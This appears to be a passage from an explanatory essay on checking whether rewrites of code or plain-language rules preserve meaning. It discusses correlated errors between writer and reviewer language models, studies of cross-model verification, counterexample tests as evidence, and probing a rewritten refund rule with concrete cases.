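Not all of GPT-5.2's extra alarms were mistakes. In one refactoring, the tool deleted a method called `upper()` from a class. The developer saw no call to it in the diff and judged that behaviour was unchanged, while GPT-5.2 flagged that any code calling the method would now fail. Neither had the rest of the project, where a search for calls would help settle the disagreement.

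A review prompt should allow an answer for cases where the model has too little context to judge. When Gheyi and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 to adapt their review prompt to diffs, it added "unknown" to the allowed answers. This changed the prompt's meaning in a helpful way, and GPT-5.4 then answered "unknown" for 18 of 44 refactorings in real projects.

### Why writer and reviewer may share a mistake

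A second model is a natural remedy for a writer that approves its own mistakes, but it helps less if both models get the same things wrong. Suppose each of two reviewers misses a share m of the changes, and their misses have a correlation of ρ. The share that both miss is

m² + ρm(1 − m).

If two reviewers each miss 20% of changes in meaning, together they miss 4% when their errors are independent, 12% when the correlation between their errors is 0.5, and 20% when they always miss the same changes.

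Reddy and colleagues found that different models tended to change the behaviour of the same functions, with an average correlation of 0.52 between pairs of models. On a few of the number traps, at least eight of the 11 models went wrong whichever prompt they received. Some correlation is inevitable because the set mixes deliberate traps with functions that need no change. The figure also describes mistakes made when rewriting, and a model may recognise a mistake in review that it would have made itself. M6 changed more traps than M1 but approved far fewer of its changes. The correlation is therefore a reason to suspect that reviewers share blind spots, but it doesn't measure how often they do.

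Evidence from other tasks suggests that a model reviewing a rewrite may share the mistakes of the model that wrote it. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices. More accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often, even when they came from different companies. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to mark another's, they found that wrong answers were marked correct if both models had given them.

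A different model can still be a better reviewer than the writer. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) tested 37 openly available models on mathematics, logic puzzles and factual questions. They measured the gain from a reviewer as the percentage of accepted answers that are correct minus the percentage of all answers that are correct. If a model answers 60% of questions correctly, and 75% of the answers the reviewer accepts are correct, the gain is 15 percentage points. Gains were largest when the reviewer came from another model family and smallest when a model reviewed its own answers. Models that were better at solving the problems were also more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or their own family.

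These two studies are compatible, because a strong outside reviewer can share many errors with the writer and still catch more than the writer would. Neither study involved comparing a text with its rewrite.

The Java results are more directly relevant and more encouraging. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each missed three of the 41 changes in behaviour, but together they detected all 41. With so few misses, the lack of overlap could be luck. The refactorings also came from conventional tools, so the results don't show whether a model would overlook changes made by a language model with similar habits.

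*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) provides the closest evidence for plain language. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote ten code modules, ten tutorials and ten presentation scripts, each with five planted errors. Two reviews by Claude in fresh sessions found 42.7% of the errors, while one such review plus one by a different model found 56.7%. But that pair was not significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so GPT-5.4 may simply have been the better reviewer. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model, did no better than Claude reviewing its own work.

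Even the mixed pair missed more than 40% of the errors. The reviewers were looking for errors in a single text, which is harder in some ways than comparing two versions, so this result doesn't measure how often they would detect changed meaning. Song is the paper's only author, and the paper has no raw model output for the same-model reviews. The paper only weakly supports using a strong model from another company as the second reviewer.

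### Asking for a counterexample instead of a verdict

If the prompt had asked for the result of each version on the inputs 5 and 2, anyone could have run both functions, seen 2 and 2.5, and known that M1 was wrong to approve its faulty division. A counterexample can be checked by running it, whereas a yes-or-no verdict is only as reliable as the model that gives it. For the same reason, the agents that searched for differences in migrated repositories had to supply repeatable tests.

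Gheyi and colleagues applied the same standard to the 41 changes in behaviour. A detection counted only if the model supplied a test that compiled with both programs, passed on one and failed on the other. This also makes it easy to combine reviewers, because one valid test from either model is enough to show a difference, and nobody has to decide between conflicting verdicts.

If a reported change counts only when the model writes a test that demonstrates it, some correct reports will be rejected. Over five attempts at each case, gpt-oss-20b failed 23 times. In eight of those failures it reported that behaviour was preserved. In the other 15 it correctly reported a change, but its test didn't compile or didn't reveal the difference. A reported change without a working test is therefore worth investigating, but it shouldn't block a rewrite by itself.

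A working test doesn't always prove that a rewrite changed a program's behaviour, either. In both of its false alarms on correct refactorings, GPT-5.4 wrote a test that used reflection, which lets a Java program inspect its own structure. The tests revealed differences, but only in details that the researchers had excluded from their definition of behaviour. The reviewer's prompt therefore has to state which differences count as changes in behaviour.

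As with a solver that runs out of time, a model's failure to find a counterexample doesn't show that the versions are equivalent.

### Rules that nobody can run

One way to check a rewritten plain-language rule is to compare it with the original field by field. Ahir's program did this, but it missed nearly every difference in everyday sentences. A model could extract the fields more flexibly, but it could also omit the same exception when extracting fields from both versions.

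Another option is to ask what each version requires in a concrete case, which is the nearest thing to running it. Take this rule for a customer-service agent:

Original: "Give a refund if the parcel arrives damaged or more than 7 days late, unless the customer has received a replacement."

Rewrite: "Refund customers whose parcel is damaged or at least a week late and who have not requested a replacement."

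The two sound almost the same, but a few cases separate them:

| Case | Original | Rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| Damaged, no replacement requested | Refund | Refund |
| Exactly 7 days late, no replacement requested | No refund | Refund |
| Damaged, replacement requested but not received | Refund | No refund |
| Still missing after 10 days, no replacement requested | Unclear | Refund |

The last case is useful because it shows that the rewrite settled a question the author left open.

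The model should answer the questions about each version in a separate session, without seeing the other version. M1 went wrong partly because it inferred the same behaviour from the same symbol in both programs, and a model could make the same mistake with two similar sentences. "Unclear" should be a permitted answer, so that the model doesn't have to guess. The model should also answer each question several times, because answers vary from run to run. In the TextBlob study, gpt-oss-20b gave the same verdict in all three runs for only 78% of the diffs. If the answers for the original vary, one different answer for the rewrite is weak evidence that the meaning changed.

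None of the studies discussed here measures how many changes such questions detect, so the argument for them rests on the analogy with testing. Like tests, they can't reveal a change in a case that nobody tried. If the same model chooses the cases and answers the questions, it may miss the same possibility both times. Past complaints and disputes are a good source of cases because they record situations that the author didn't foresee. For rules about groups, one case should always be an empty group.

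People have trouble comparing versions too. According to Gheyi and colleagues, experienced developers of IntelliJ IDEA, a widely used programming tool, at first could not understand a report that one of its refactorings changed a program's behaviour. The program was the short one from the first section that reads from an empty array. Two of the researchers also reviewed GPT-5.4's verdicts on the 44 refactorings in real projects. They agreed on 42, but even after discussion could not tell from the diffs whether behaviour had changed in the other two.

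A model's explanation may not make this review easier, since M1's explanations were articulate and Phi-4 often gave a wrong reason for a correct rejection. Showing the author one case with the two answers is probably better. For example, the author can answer this question without comparing the two texts: "A parcel is exactly 7 days late. The old rule gives no refund and the new one does. Did you want that?"
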